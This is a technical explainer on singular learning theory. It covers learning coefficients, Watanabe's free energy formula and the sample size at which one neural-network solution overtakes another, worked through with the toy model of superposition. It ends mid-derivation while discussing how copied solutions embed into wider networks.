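# How model size changes the loss gap between competing solutions, and the sample size at which one overtakes another

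## Loss, learning coefficient and free energy

A neural network can often solve one task in several ways. For example, a network learning addition on a clock face can store the answer to every sum in its training data, or it can compute sums by a rule that also works on new ones. Both solutions fit the training examples, and which one the network learns depends on the number of examples and the size of the network. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed from the end of the 1990s, describes this choice quantitatively. It gives each solution a score called its free energy, where lower is better. The score adds a term for how badly the solution fits the data to a term for how finely its parameters must be tuned. The balance between the two terms shifts as the number of examples grows, so the ranking of solutions can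 change. A larger network changes both terms.

### Parameters, size and loss

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, writes one layer as $x \mapsto \sigma(Wx+b)$. The layer multiplies the input by a matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate. A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Each coordinate of the result is a unit, or neuron. Width is the number of units in a layer and depth is the number of layers. A layer with $h$ inputs and $h$ outputs has $h^2+h$ parameters, so doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameter count, while doubling the depth only doubles it. Below, $d$ is the number of parameters and $w$ is the list of all of them, a point in $d$-dimensional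 space.

For an input $x$, the network with parameters $w$ assigns a probability $p(y|x,w)$ to each possible answer $y$. The loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer. Logarithms here are natural, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69. The training loss $L_n(w)$ is the average over the $n$ training examples, and the expected loss $L(w)$ is the average over the distribution the examples come from. This setup covers the usual losses of machine learning, including squared error and cross-entropy (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023, *The Local Learning Coefficient*).

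### The posterior, and what counts as a solution

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters that expresses which settings are plausible before any data arrive. Seeing $n$ examples multiplies the density at each point by the probability that the network at that point gave to those examples, which is $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. Rescaled so that the total is one, the product is the posterior:

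$$p(w|D_n) = \frac{\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

Small differences in loss have a large effect over many examples. If one parameter setting has a loss 0.01 per example higher than another, then after 1,000 examples its likelihood is lower by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

Nobody trains large networks by Bayesian inference. The standard method is gradient descent, which starts at one random point, repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the training loss, and stops at a single point that depends on the start and the route. The posterior depends on neither, and it spreads probability over the entire parameter space, including places that no downhill path would reach. The theorems of singular learning theory are exact only for the posterior, and Levine calls it a central open question whether they also predict what gradient descent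 selects.

A single point has posterior probability zero, so a "way of solving the task" has to be a region. A solution here is a closed, bounded region of parameter space with a point $w^*$ in its interior where the expected loss is the lowest in that region, and the solution's loss is the loss at $w^*$. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call this a "phase" in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Their example is a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. In one of its solutions, the weight vectors of five inputs form a regular pentagon and the network drops the sixth input. Rotating the pentagon changes the parameters but not the reconstruction, so the rotated copies all belong to the same solution, and the lowest loss in the region is reached at a family of points.

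This definition is loose, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't specify where one region ends and the next begins. This matters little for the leading terms of what follows, because the points very near the best loss dominate.

### The learning coefficient

How many parameter settings in a region do almost as well as the best one? For a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all points in the region whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $w^*$. As the tolerance shrinks, this volume shrinks too, and the speed at which it does so is the quantity of interest:

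$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1} \quad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient of the solution, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. In mathematics $\lambda$ is also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and papers on neural networks use "local learning coefficient" to stress that it belongs to one neighbourhood. A small $\lambda$ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so near-optimal settings are plentiful and the solution is degenerate. Lau and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ in terms of information. When $m=1$, it takes $\lambda$ more bits to locate the good parameters each time an already small tolerance is halved.

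Three simple loss functions illustrate this. In each, the parameters run from −1 to 1, the prior is uniform, and the lowest loss is zero.

For $L(w)=w^2$ on $[-1,1]$, the loss is below $\varepsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This interval has length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ out of a total of 2, so its normalized volume is $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, which gives $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.

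With $L(w_1,w_2)=w_1^2+w_2^2$, the near-optimal points fill a disc of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\varepsilon$, out of a total of 4, so $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$. The second parameter also has to be close to its optimal value, which adds another $1/2$ to $\lambda$.

The loss $L(w_1,w_2)=(w_1w_2)^2$ also has two parameters, but it is zero whenever either of them is zero. The best points form a cross made of the two axes. To find the volume, write $\delta=\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and look at the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. There the condition is $w_1w_2<\delta$. Every point with $w_1<\delta$ satisfies it, which gives an area of $\delta$. For larger $w_1$ the second parameter must stay below $\delta/w_1$, and adding up those strips gives $\delta\log(1/\delta)$. The other quarters are mirror images, so

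$$V(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\varepsilon\right).$$

The exponent is 1/2, as it would be with only one parameter, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The logarithm comes from the centre of the cross. Near any other point of the cross, only one direction raises the loss, so the volume scales as it does for $w^2$.

| Loss | λ | m | Share of prior within ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.000001 |
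|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 0.000079% |
| $(w_1w_2)^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 33% | 5.6% | 0.79% |

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) lists the general rules behind these cases. If a loss is the sum of two parts that depend on separate parameters, its learning coefficient is the sum of theirs, and if it is the product of such parts, its coefficient is the smaller of the two. Not every loss splits up this way, but if a loss is analytic (it equals a convergent power series near each point), a theorem of Hironaka in algebraic geometry guarantees a change of coordinates after which it looks locally like a product of powers. This is why $\lambda$ exists for such complicated functions and is always rational.

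### Why networks have fewer effective parameters than parameters

A statistical model is regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the predictions respond to small parameter changes, has no flat directions. In a regular model, the loss curves upward in all $d$ directions around its best point. The disc calculation then carries over to $d$ dimensions and gives $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$, so every solution in the model has the same complexity, determined by the number of parameters.

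All other models are singular, and for them $\lambda$ is at most $d/2$. A smooth loss rises no faster than some quadratic bowl around an interior minimum, so its near-optimal set contains the bowl's. The volume of that set therefore shrinks no faster than the bowl's, and its exponent $\lambda$ is no larger than the bowl's exponent, $d/2$. This argument needs a prior that is positive at the best point. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, vanishes at singular points and reverses the inequality.

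Neural networks are singular because many changes to their parameters have no effect on the output. For example, doubling all the weights coming into a ReLU unit and halving all the weights going out leaves the network's function unchanged. If the outgoing weights of a unit are all zero, its incoming weights can be anything. Each independent direction of this kind lowers the upper bound on $\lambda$ by one half. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher information matrix of a feedforward ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights, so singularity is the normal condition in these networks.

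For the pentagon, the network has 12 weights and 6 biases (the entries of $b$), or 18 parameters. Four directions in parameter space leave the loss unchanged. One rotates the pentagon, and the other three make small changes to the two weights and bias of the dropped input. The remaining 14 directions change the loss, and half of 14 is 7, the learning coefficient that Chen and colleagues derive.

Based on such cases, Murfet and colleagues interpret $2\lambda$ as the effective number of parameters near a solution. This number can be fractional, so it can't always be found by counting free directions. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) analyzes a small neural network with three parameters whose excess loss is $(ab+c)^2+a^2b^4$. Its learning coefficient is 3/4, which gives 1.5 effective parameters.

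The learning coefficient $\lambda$ measures how complex a solution is for a particular model, so a low value need not mean that the solution is simple in the everyday sense. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1 and computes $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a simple function, such as returning the input unchanged, and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If the simple function is the truth, the excess loss near $w=1$ grows like the square of the distance and $\lambda=1/2$. If the lookup table is the truth, the excess loss near $w=0$ grows like $w^{16}$ and $\lambda=1/16$. The lookup table is much more degenerate purely because of how this model parametrises it. The same algorithm can therefore have a different coefficient in a network of another size. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived and think real networks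 might behave less arbitrarily.

Exact coefficients are known for only a few kinds of model, so researchers estimate them for other networks. Lau and colleagues draw random parameter settings from a flattened version of the posterior, with a penalty that keeps them near a trained solution, and measure how much the training loss rises on average. Multiplying that rise by $n/\log n$ gives the estimate. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no nonlinear function between layers, and theory gives their exact coefficients. For ordinary networks the true coefficients are unknown, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models rather than trusting the absolute values.

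### Free energy

The free energy of a solution is minus the logarithm of its share of the integral $Z_n$:

$$F_n(\text{region}) = -\log \int_{\text{region}} \varphi(w)\,e^{-nL_n(w)}\,dw.$$

The posterior probability of the region is $e^{-F_n}$ divided by $Z_n$, so low free energy and high posterior weight are the same thing.

The integral is hopeless to compute directly for a network of any size, but its behaviour for large $n$ follows from the volume law. Ignore for a moment the difference between training loss and expected loss. A point whose loss exceeds the best by much more than $1/n$ gets multiplied by a tiny factor and hardly counts. A point whose excess is much less than $1/n$ counts almost fully. The integral is therefore about $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}$ times the volume $V(1/n)$, which by the law above is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives Watanabe's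 free energy formula:

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

The first term measures how poorly the solution fits the data. It is the solution's loss summed over every example, so it grows in proportion to the amount of data.

The term $\lambda\log n$ grows because, with more data, parameters must match the best point more closely to remain acceptable. The set of acceptable parameters therefore shrinks, and the smaller set has less prior probability. Each doubling of the data adds $\lambda\log 2$ nats, or $\lambda$ bits.

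The $\log\log n$ term lowers the free energy of solutions with a multiplicity above 1, such as the centre of the cross, because the volume of nearby parameters with almost the same loss is somewhat larger than the exponent alone suggests. The term grows extremely slowly with $n$.

The last term contains everything that stays bounded as $n$ grows: the region's prior weight, how steeply the loss rises in the directions where it isn't flat, and a random part that depends on which examples were in the sample. Many applications drop this term. Chen and colleagues combine it with the $\log\log n$ term into one number per solution, which they treat as constant.

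Computing the integrals directly for the three toy losses, with the expected loss standing in for the training loss, shows how much error comes from dropping the constant term. At $n=1{,}000$ the free energy of $w^2$ is 3.57, while $\lambda\log n$ gives 3.45. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$ the free energy is 7.15, while $\lambda\log n$ gives 6.91, so the short formula is accurate to a few per cent in both cases. For $(w_1w_2)^2$ the free energy is 2.08, but $\lambda\log n$ gives 3.45 and including the $\log\log n$ term gives 1.52. Neither is close, and the constant left over after including the $\log\log n$ term is about a quarter of the total.

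In the regular case the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard criterion for comparing models, whose complexity penalty is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. Rao, in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (2026), compares the formula with BIC for linear regression with intrinsic rank $r$, where the integral has an exact solution. There $\lambda=r/2$ however many parameters the model has, so BIC overstates the penalty by $(d/2-\lambda)\log n$. With 100 parameters, rank 10 and 1,000 examples, the error is about 311. A difference of only 10 already means a factor of 22,000 in posterior weight.

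Watanabe's theorem requires the log-likelihood to be an analytic function of the parameters. Networks with ReLU units do not always meet this condition because ReLU has a kink at zero. In the toy network above, Chen and colleagues find that the loss is analytic at many of the solutions of interest but not at the square-shaped ones. The theorem also requires a bound on how much the excess loss varies from example to example, relative to its average near the best point. This bound holds automatically when the network can represent the true distribution exactly. A solution with a higher loss than the best possible one does not represent that distribution exactly, so the bound becomes an extra assumption. Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable this assumption is for networks that learn from real data.

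## The sample size at which one solution overtakes another

Suppose that one network can solve a task in two ways. Solution A is the simpler one, with learning coefficient $\lambda_A$ and loss $L_A$. Solution B has a larger learning coefficient $\lambda_B$ and a lower loss $L_B$. Two differences decide between them:

$$\Delta L = L_A - L_B, \qquad \Delta\lambda = \lambda_B - \lambda_A.$$

The loss gap $\Delta L$ is how much lower B's loss is per example, and the complexity gap $\Delta\lambda$ is how much more finely B's parameters need tuning. Both are positive here. The next three subsections derive their results algebraically from the two leading terms of the free energy formula, with the expected loss in place of the training loss. They ignore the $\log\log n$ term and the bounded terms, so the results are only as accurate as that approximation.

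### The crossover equation

Subtracting one free energy from the other gives

$$F_A - F_B \approx n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\,\log n.$$

When this difference is positive, B has the lower free energy. In terms of posterior weight, the odds of B against A are about $e^{n\Delta L}/n^{\Delta\lambda}$. The numerator grows exponentially with the number of examples and the denominator only as a power, so B must take over eventually, however small its advantage per example. The crossover sample size $n^*$ is where the odds are even:

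$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = R, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

The crossover sample size depends only on the ratio $R$, so a complexity gap of 1 with a loss gap of 0.01 gives the same crossover as a complexity gap of 100 with a loss gap of 1.

The equation can also be read as the condition for two messages to be equally long. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who transmits a dataset in two parts. The first part describes a setting of the network's parameters, and the second encodes the data using that network's predictions. A rougher description shortens the first part but lengthens the second, and the total is shortest when the description's error per example shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. They prove that this total exceeds the shortest possible encoding of the data by $\lambda\log n$ to leading order. On this reading,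 B's description is $\Delta\lambda\log n$ longer than A's, but B shortens the encoding of each example by $\Delta L$, and $n^*$ is the sample size at which these differences cancel. The proof assumes that the network can match the true distribution exactly. Solution A has a positive loss gap and so can't match it, which means this reading goes beyond what the theorem proves.

To solve for $n^*$, write $u=\log n^*$. The equation becomes $e^u = Ru$, or $-u\,e^{-u} = -1/R$. The function that undoes $x \mapsto xe^x$ is the Lambert function $W$, so $-u = W(-1/R)$ and

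$$n^* = -R\;W_{-1}\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{R}\right).$$

The subscript in $W_{-1}$ selects one of the two real values that the Lambert function has for arguments between $-1/e$ and 0, one above −1 and one below it. The lower branch, $W_{-1}$, gives $\log n^*$ above 1, so the crossover is above $e\approx 2.7$ examples. The upper branch gives a second solution between 1 and 2.7 examples, which is too few for a formula that assumes large $n$.

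If $R$ is below $e$, there is no crossover. For $n>1$, the function $n/\log n$ has its minimum at $n=e$, where it equals $e$, so it always exceeds such an $R$. This means $n\Delta L$ exceeds $\Delta\lambda\log n$ at every sample size, and B always has the lower free energy. For instance, if B is better by half a nat per example (a nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms) and the complexity gap is 1, then $R=2$. The exact threshold is only a rough guide, because the dropped terms easily outweigh the leading ones at a handful of examples. In practice, if $R is small enough, there is no stage in which A matters.

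| R | Crossover n* | Rise in n* when R rises by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.95% |
| 10 | 36 | 1.39% |
| 100 | 647 | 1.18% |
| 1,000 | 9,118 | 1.12% |
| 10,000 | 116,671 | 1.09% |
| 1,000,000 | 16.6 million | 1.06% |

### What a change of size does

The last column of the table follows from taking logarithms of the crossover equation, which gives $\log n^* - \log\log n^* = \log R$. Differentiating,

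$$\frac{d\log n^*}{d\log R} = \frac{\log n^*}{\log n^*-1}.$$

A 1% rise in $R$ therefore raises the crossover $n^*$ by $\log n^*/(\log n^*-1)$ per cent, which is always more than 1% but approaches 1% as $n^*$ grows. The effect compounds for large changes, so doubling $R$ from 100 to 200 multiplies $n^*$ by 2.25, from 647 to 1,457.

As the network grows, with A and B followed as fixed algorithms, both gaps may change. Since $R$ is the complexity gap divided by the loss gap, the crossover moves later only if the complexity gap grows by a larger proportion than the loss gap, counting shrinkage as negative growth. This is the size rule. Looking at the complexity gap alone can give the wrong answer. Suppose that a larger network raises the complexity gap from 20 to 30 and the loss gap from 0.02 to 0.04. Then $R$ falls from 1,000 to 750, and the crossover moves earlier, from 9,118 examples to about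 6,600.

If the gaps follow power laws in the width $h$, say $\Delta\lambda\propto h^a$ and $\Delta L\propto h^b$, then $R\propto h^{a-b}$, so whether $R$ grows or shrinks with width depends only on the sign of $a-b$.

The table shows what happens to the crossover in each case. "Changes sign" in a row heading means B becomes the simpler solution in the larger network, and in a column heading it means B becomes the solution with the higher loss.

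| | Loss gap grows | Loss gap fixed | Loss gap shrinks | Loss gap changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Complexity gap grows** | Later if the complexity gap grows by the larger factor, earlier if the loss gap does | Later | Later | None: A at every n |
| **Complexity gap fixed** | Earlier | No change | Later | None: A at every n |
| **Complexity gap shrinks** | Earlier | Earlier | Later if the loss gap shrinks by the larger factor, earlier if the complexity gap does | None: A at every n |
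| **Complexity gap changes sign** | None: B at every n | None: B at every n | None: B at every n | Reversed: B at small n, A at large n |

There is a limit to how early the crossover can occur, since it disappears once $R$ falls below $e$, but it can occur arbitrarily late, since $n^*$ goes to infinity as the loss gap approaches zero. At a gap of exactly zero, the odds of A against B are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, or about 32,000 to one with a complexity gap of 1.5 and 1,000 examples. Levine describes this limiting case, in which all the solutions fit the truth exactly and the posterior share of the most degenerate ones grows with the number of examples.

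In the bottom right cell, both gaps change sign. $R$ is positive again and the equation has a solution, but A and B have exchanged roles, so more data now moves the posterior from B to A. Someone who computed $R$ from the absolute values of the gaps would find a crossover but get its direction wrong.

Two networks can also have the same $n^*$ but switch over very different ranges of sample size. With gaps of 1 and 0.01, the crossover is at 647 examples, and the odds go from nine to one against B to nine to one in favour between about 370 and 900 examples. If both gaps are ten times larger, the crossover is still at 647, but the same change in odds happens between about 620 and 670. So if growth multiplies both gaps by the same factor, the crossover doesn't move but becomes much more abrupt.

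### Three or more solutions

With several solutions, pairwise crossovers are not enough, because a solution can overtake one rival after another has already overtaken both. A picture makes this easier to follow. Mark each solution as a point with its learning coefficient on the horizontal axis and its loss on the vertical axis. Dividing the free energy by $n$ gives

$$\frac{F}{n} \approx L + s\lambda, \qquad s=\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

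Points of equal free energy lie on a straight line with slope $-s$, and lower lines have lower free energy. The best solution at a given $n$ is the first point that a line of this slope touches as it moves up from below. More data makes $s$ smaller and the line flatter, so the point of contact moves right, towards more complex solutions with lower loss.

A line that approaches a set of points from the lower left first touches them at a corner of their lower-left convex hull, the boundary that a string would trace if pulled tight around the points on that side. Suppose a solution B lies above the segment between A and C. At B's learning coefficient, the segment has a lower loss than B, so B's value of $L+s\lambda$ is higher than a weighted average of A's and C's values, and therefore higher than the smaller of the two. This holds for every $s$, and so for every sample size. B therefore never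 has the lowest free energy, even if it has a lower loss than A and a lower learning coefficient than C.

The edges of the hull give the sample sizes at which one solution overtakes another. The edge between two neighbouring corners has slope $-1/R$, with $R$ taken for that pair. The edges get flatter from left to right, so the crossovers come in order of increasing sample size. Chen and colleagues derive the same condition in reverse, starting from a sequence of switches at increasing sample sizes and showing that the slopes along it must become less and less negative. Since $\log n/n$ is never above $1/e$, or about 0.37, the corners to the left of an edge steeper than that are not reached at any sample size, which is the earlier rule about $R<e$.

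Here is a made-up example with three solutions:

| Solution | λ | Loss | λ in the larger network | Loss in the larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.30 |
| B | 20 | 0.10 | 36 | 0.10 |
| C | 40 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.05 |

In the smaller network, B overtakes A at 282 examples, and C overtakes B at about 3,230. In the larger network, only B's learning coefficient is different. B would now overtake A at about 880 examples, but C overtakes B at about 500 and A at about 800, so B never has the lowest free energy and C directly follows A. C takes over at about a quarter of the earlier sample size, and someone who tracked only C might conclude that it had become simpler or better, although C itself did not change.

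Growth can also create a stage, when a point drops below a segment it used to lie above. It can reorder stages only if two learning coefficients switch order, because the sequence always runs from low $\lambda$ to high. The size rule for a pair gives the point at which the two solutions trade places, but whether anyone would see it happen depends on every other solution in the network.

### The test case: polygons in the toy model of superposition

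Chen and colleagues published the crossover equation in 2023, with an extra constant term, and tested it on a network small enough for exact values to be calculated. The network, which is the one with the pentagon described earlier, is a toy model of superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In each example, one of six inputs, chosen at random, has a random value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The network multiplies the six numbers by a matrix $W$ to get two numbers, multiplies these by the transpose of $W$, adds six biases and applies ReLU. Its loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

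Each input has a weight vector in the plane, and the solutions of interest are regular polygons formed by these vectors. Three of these polygons matter for the crossover.

| Solution | λ | Loss | What happens to the sixth input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | The network always outputs zero for it |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | The network always outputs 1/12 for it |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | It has its own weight vector |

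The 5⁺-gon always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input, which is that input's average value and so the best constant guess. This lowers the loss by exactly $(1/12)^2$, or about 0.0069, compared with the 5-gon. The sixth input's bias must now equal 1/12 and both its weights must be zero, which removes the three free directions that the dropped input gives the 5-gon and raises $\lambda$ by 3/2. Those three parameters are also fixed in the 6-gon, so it has the same learning coefficient as the 5⁺-gon, but it reconstructs all six inputs.

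For the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the complexity gap is 1.5 and the loss gap is 0.02055. Their ratio is 73, so the crossover equation gives 445 examples.

That calculation uses the losses as the paper prints them, which omit a factor of one half. The paper's probability model is Gaussian, proportional to $\exp(-\frac12\|x-f(x,w)\|^2)$, so its negative logarithm is half the squared error. Halving both losses halves the loss gap, doubles $R$ to 146 and moves the crossover to about 1,010 examples.

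Chen and colleagues use the printed losses and add a constant of 2.75 to the 6-gon's free energy relative to the 5-gon's. The constant comes from their prior, a standard normal distribution, which has lower density at the 6-gon because the 6-gon's weights and biases are larger. This gives a predicted crossover at 601 examples. With the same constant and halved losses, the crossover would be at about 1,320.

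They sampled the posterior at a series of sample sizes with a Markov chain method, which visits each region of parameter space in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sample size they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each, keeping 3,000 parameter settings per dataset. They sorted these by the number of corners of the polygon around the weight vectors and the number of positive biases. The 5-gon was the most common type at 500 examples, and the 6-gon overtook it between 600 and 700 to become the most common.

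This agrees well with 601, but the agreement is hard to interpret. The paper describes the sampler as using the Gaussian model, which halves the squared error. Under that model, the paper's constant would put the switch at about 1,320 examples, yet sampling at 1,000 found mostly 6-gons. Either the sampler used the undivided squared error and the prediction was good, or it used the halved error and the prediction came out right because a missing factor of two compensated for an incomplete constant. For the halved losses to give a switch at 650 examples, the constant would have to be about −3 instead of +2.75. That is possible, because the paper's constant includes only the density of the prior, and a full one would also include how steeply the loss rises around each polygon. The paper does not settle which explanation is right, but the experiment does support the order of the stages and a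 switch at some hundreds of examples.

The samples are reliable only over a limited range of example counts. Below about 400 examples, the posterior is spread out and many samples resemble no known polygon. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the match there. At 4,000 examples, the chains got stuck near where they started, most of them in 5⁺-gons.

### A solution that never has the lowest free energy

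The 5⁺-gon is a simple example of the hull argument. It has the same learning coefficient as the 6-gon, but its loss is 0.01361 higher. To leading order, its free energy therefore exceeds the 6-gon's by $0.01361\,n$ at every sample size $n$, so it can never be the lowest. The factor of two doesn't affect this conclusion, because halving the losses halves the difference without changing its sign.

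Yet the 5⁺-gon does overtake the 5-gon. The gaps for that pair are 1.5 and 0.00694, which gives a crossover at about 1,590 examples with the printed losses. By then the 6-gon's free energy is more than 21 below both, which gives it over a billion times the posterior weight of either, so the 5-gon and the 5⁺-gon swap order when both have almost no probability. The constant doesn't make the 5⁺-gon the most likely solution at small sample sizes either. It puts the 5⁺-gon ahead of the 6-gon below about 200 examples, but the 5-gon is ahead of both there. The sampling is consistent with this. At 1,000 examples the 6-gon was the most common solution, followed by the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon, and near the changeover 5⁺-gons were much less likely than the other two.

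A version with five inputs shows the same pattern among simpler solutions. The plain square has a loss of 0.0667, the 4⁺-gon (a square with a constant guess for the fifth input) has 0.0567, and the 5-gon has 0.0158. The samples went straight from squares to 5-gons, as the formula predicts. The loss isn't smooth at the squares, so their learning coefficients are given as ranges, 4 to 5.5 for the plain square and 5 to 6.5 for the 4⁺-gon, compared with 7 for the 5-gon. If the values in the two ranges are paired in order, adding the constant guess raises $\lambda$ by 1 and lowers the loss by 0.01, a ratio of 100. Going straight from the square to the 5-gon has a ratio between 30 and 59, so the 5-gon overtakes the square at a smaller sample size than the 4⁺-gon would.

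### More inputs as a worked case of the size rule

Chen and colleagues also give exact losses for polygons in networks with more inputs, which allows a check on how the size rule works. With $c$ inputs the network has $3c$ parameters. The 5-gon keeps a learning coefficient of 7 and the 6-gon keeps 8.5, because each additional dropped input brings three parameters that can change freely. The losses are

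$$L_{5} = \frac{0.23738 + c - 5}{3c}, \qquad L_{6}=\frac{0.86746+c-6}{3c}.$$

The loss gap between the 5-gon and the 6-gon is $0.1233/c$. Each example activates only one input, so the input that the 6-gon represents and the 5-gon drops is active less often as $c$ grows. The complexity gap is fixed while the loss gap shrinks, so the crossover should move to a larger sample size in every step. The table applies the crossover equation to the printed losses, without constants. It covers only plain polygons, not the variants with positive biases.

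| Inputs | Parameters | Loss gap, 5-gon to 6-gon | R | 5-gon to 6-gon | 6-gon to 7-gon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0.02055 | 73 | 445 | none |
| 7 | 21 | 0.01762 | 85 | 535 | about 2,020 |
| 8 | 24 | 0.01541 | 97 | 627 | about 2,350 |

Going from six inputs to seven raises $R$ by 17% and the crossover sample size by 20%, as the sensitivity formula predicts. With eight inputs, an 8-gon with a separate vector for every input becomes possible. Although it represents every input, it has a higher loss than the 7-gon (0.1155 against 0.1145) because eight vectors in a plane interfere with each other too much. Its learning coefficient is also higher (11.5 against 10), so it has no stage at any sample size.

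The task grows along with the network, which is why the loss gap shrinks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Sampling stopped at six inputs, and the rows for seven and eight are only predictions.

### What gradient descent did in the same network

The posterior switches between solutions as the number of examples changes, whereas gradient descent has a fixed number of examples and changes solution during training, if at all. Chen and colleagues trained the six-input network on 1,000 examples in two sets of runs. In one set, they started it close to a square, with a little noise, so that it would pass through high-loss solutions. In the other, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 examples.

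In both sets, the training loss stayed on plateaus for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The plateaus were at the losses of the classified polygons. When the loss dropped, the estimated learning coefficient went up, so training moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, in the same direction as the posterior moves with more data. One sequence went from a variant of the square to the 4⁺-gon, the 5-gon and then the 5⁺-gon.

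No run went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. With 1,000 examples the posterior is mostly on 6-gons, but the longest sequence ended at the 5⁺-gon, which never has the lowest free energy. Based on the printed losses, the odds at 1,000 examples are about 30 to one in favour of the 5-gon over the 5⁺-gon. Gradient descent still moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon because the move lowers the loss and a downhill route exists. Chen and colleagues suggest that the switch to the 6-gon may be possible but unlikely at each step, since the two regions could be far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss.

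From this they propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. A step in training lowers the loss, so by the crossover equation the hypothesis mostly depends on whether the learning coefficient rises. It rose in all the transitions they saw, but for two of them the predicted crossover is at such a small sample size that they call the analysis inconclusive. The hypothesis allows the crossover to be at a different sample size from the one used in training, and allows one solution to overtake another when neither is the best. The step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon fits the hypothesis only with both allowances. So even if the hypothesis is true, we can't use it to predict which solution a network will reach with a given amount of data.

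The same experiments show how precise the inputs to the crossover equation need to be. The exact learning coefficients are known for these polygons, and Chen and colleagues' sampling estimates were 7.7 for the 5-gon, 9.0 for the 6-gon and 9.9 for the 5⁺-gon. The estimates rank the 5⁺-gon above the 6-gon, though their exact values are equal. The standard deviations were 0.85 for the 5-gon and 0.59 for the 6-gon. The estimated complexity gap between these two is 1.3, close to the true 1.5, but its uncertainty is about 1.0 if the two errors are independent. Changing the gap by one standard deviation in either direction gives predicted crossovers from roughly 60 to 760 examples. The loss gap is much easier to measure. For larger networks, where nobody knows the exact coefficients, most of the uncertainty in a predicted crossover will come from the complexity gap, because it is a small difference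 between two noisy numbers.

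## What counts as the same algorithm in a larger model

Under the size rule, solutions A and B stay the same algorithms as the network grows. But a larger network has more parameters, so its parameter settings can't be identical to those of the smaller one, and "the same algorithm" needs a definition. Three definitions are in use, and they lead to different forecasts for the loss gap.

If "the same algorithm" means a copy of the smaller network's solution, the larger network computes exactly the same function and has the same loss. The loss gap between two copied solutions therefore does not change with model size, so model size can shift the crossover only by changing the complexity gap.

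If "the same algorithm" means the same method, the larger network follows the same procedure with more resources, such as more stored cases or finer precision. Each solution's loss then usually falls as the model grows, at a rate that depends on the method, so the loss gap between two solutions can grow, shrink or change sign.

The behaviour reading starts from trained networks and groups those that act alike on some set of tests, for instance those that answer the training cases correctly but fail on new ones. The loss gap is then found by measurement.

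### Copying a solution into a wider network

The copy reading is based on a result in *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which proves that the loss landscape of a network "contains" every critical point of every narrower network of the same depth. A critical point is a parameter setting where the gradient of the loss is zero. It may be a minimum, or a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

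Their construction adds one unit at a time by splitting an existing unit in two. A network with a single hidden unit is enough to show why this works:

$$f(x) = a\,\sigma(wx+b)+c.$$

Let $e$ be the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the network's output, and let $\mathbb{E}$ be the average over examples. At a critical point the derivatives with respect to $a$, $w$, $b$ and $c$ all vanish:

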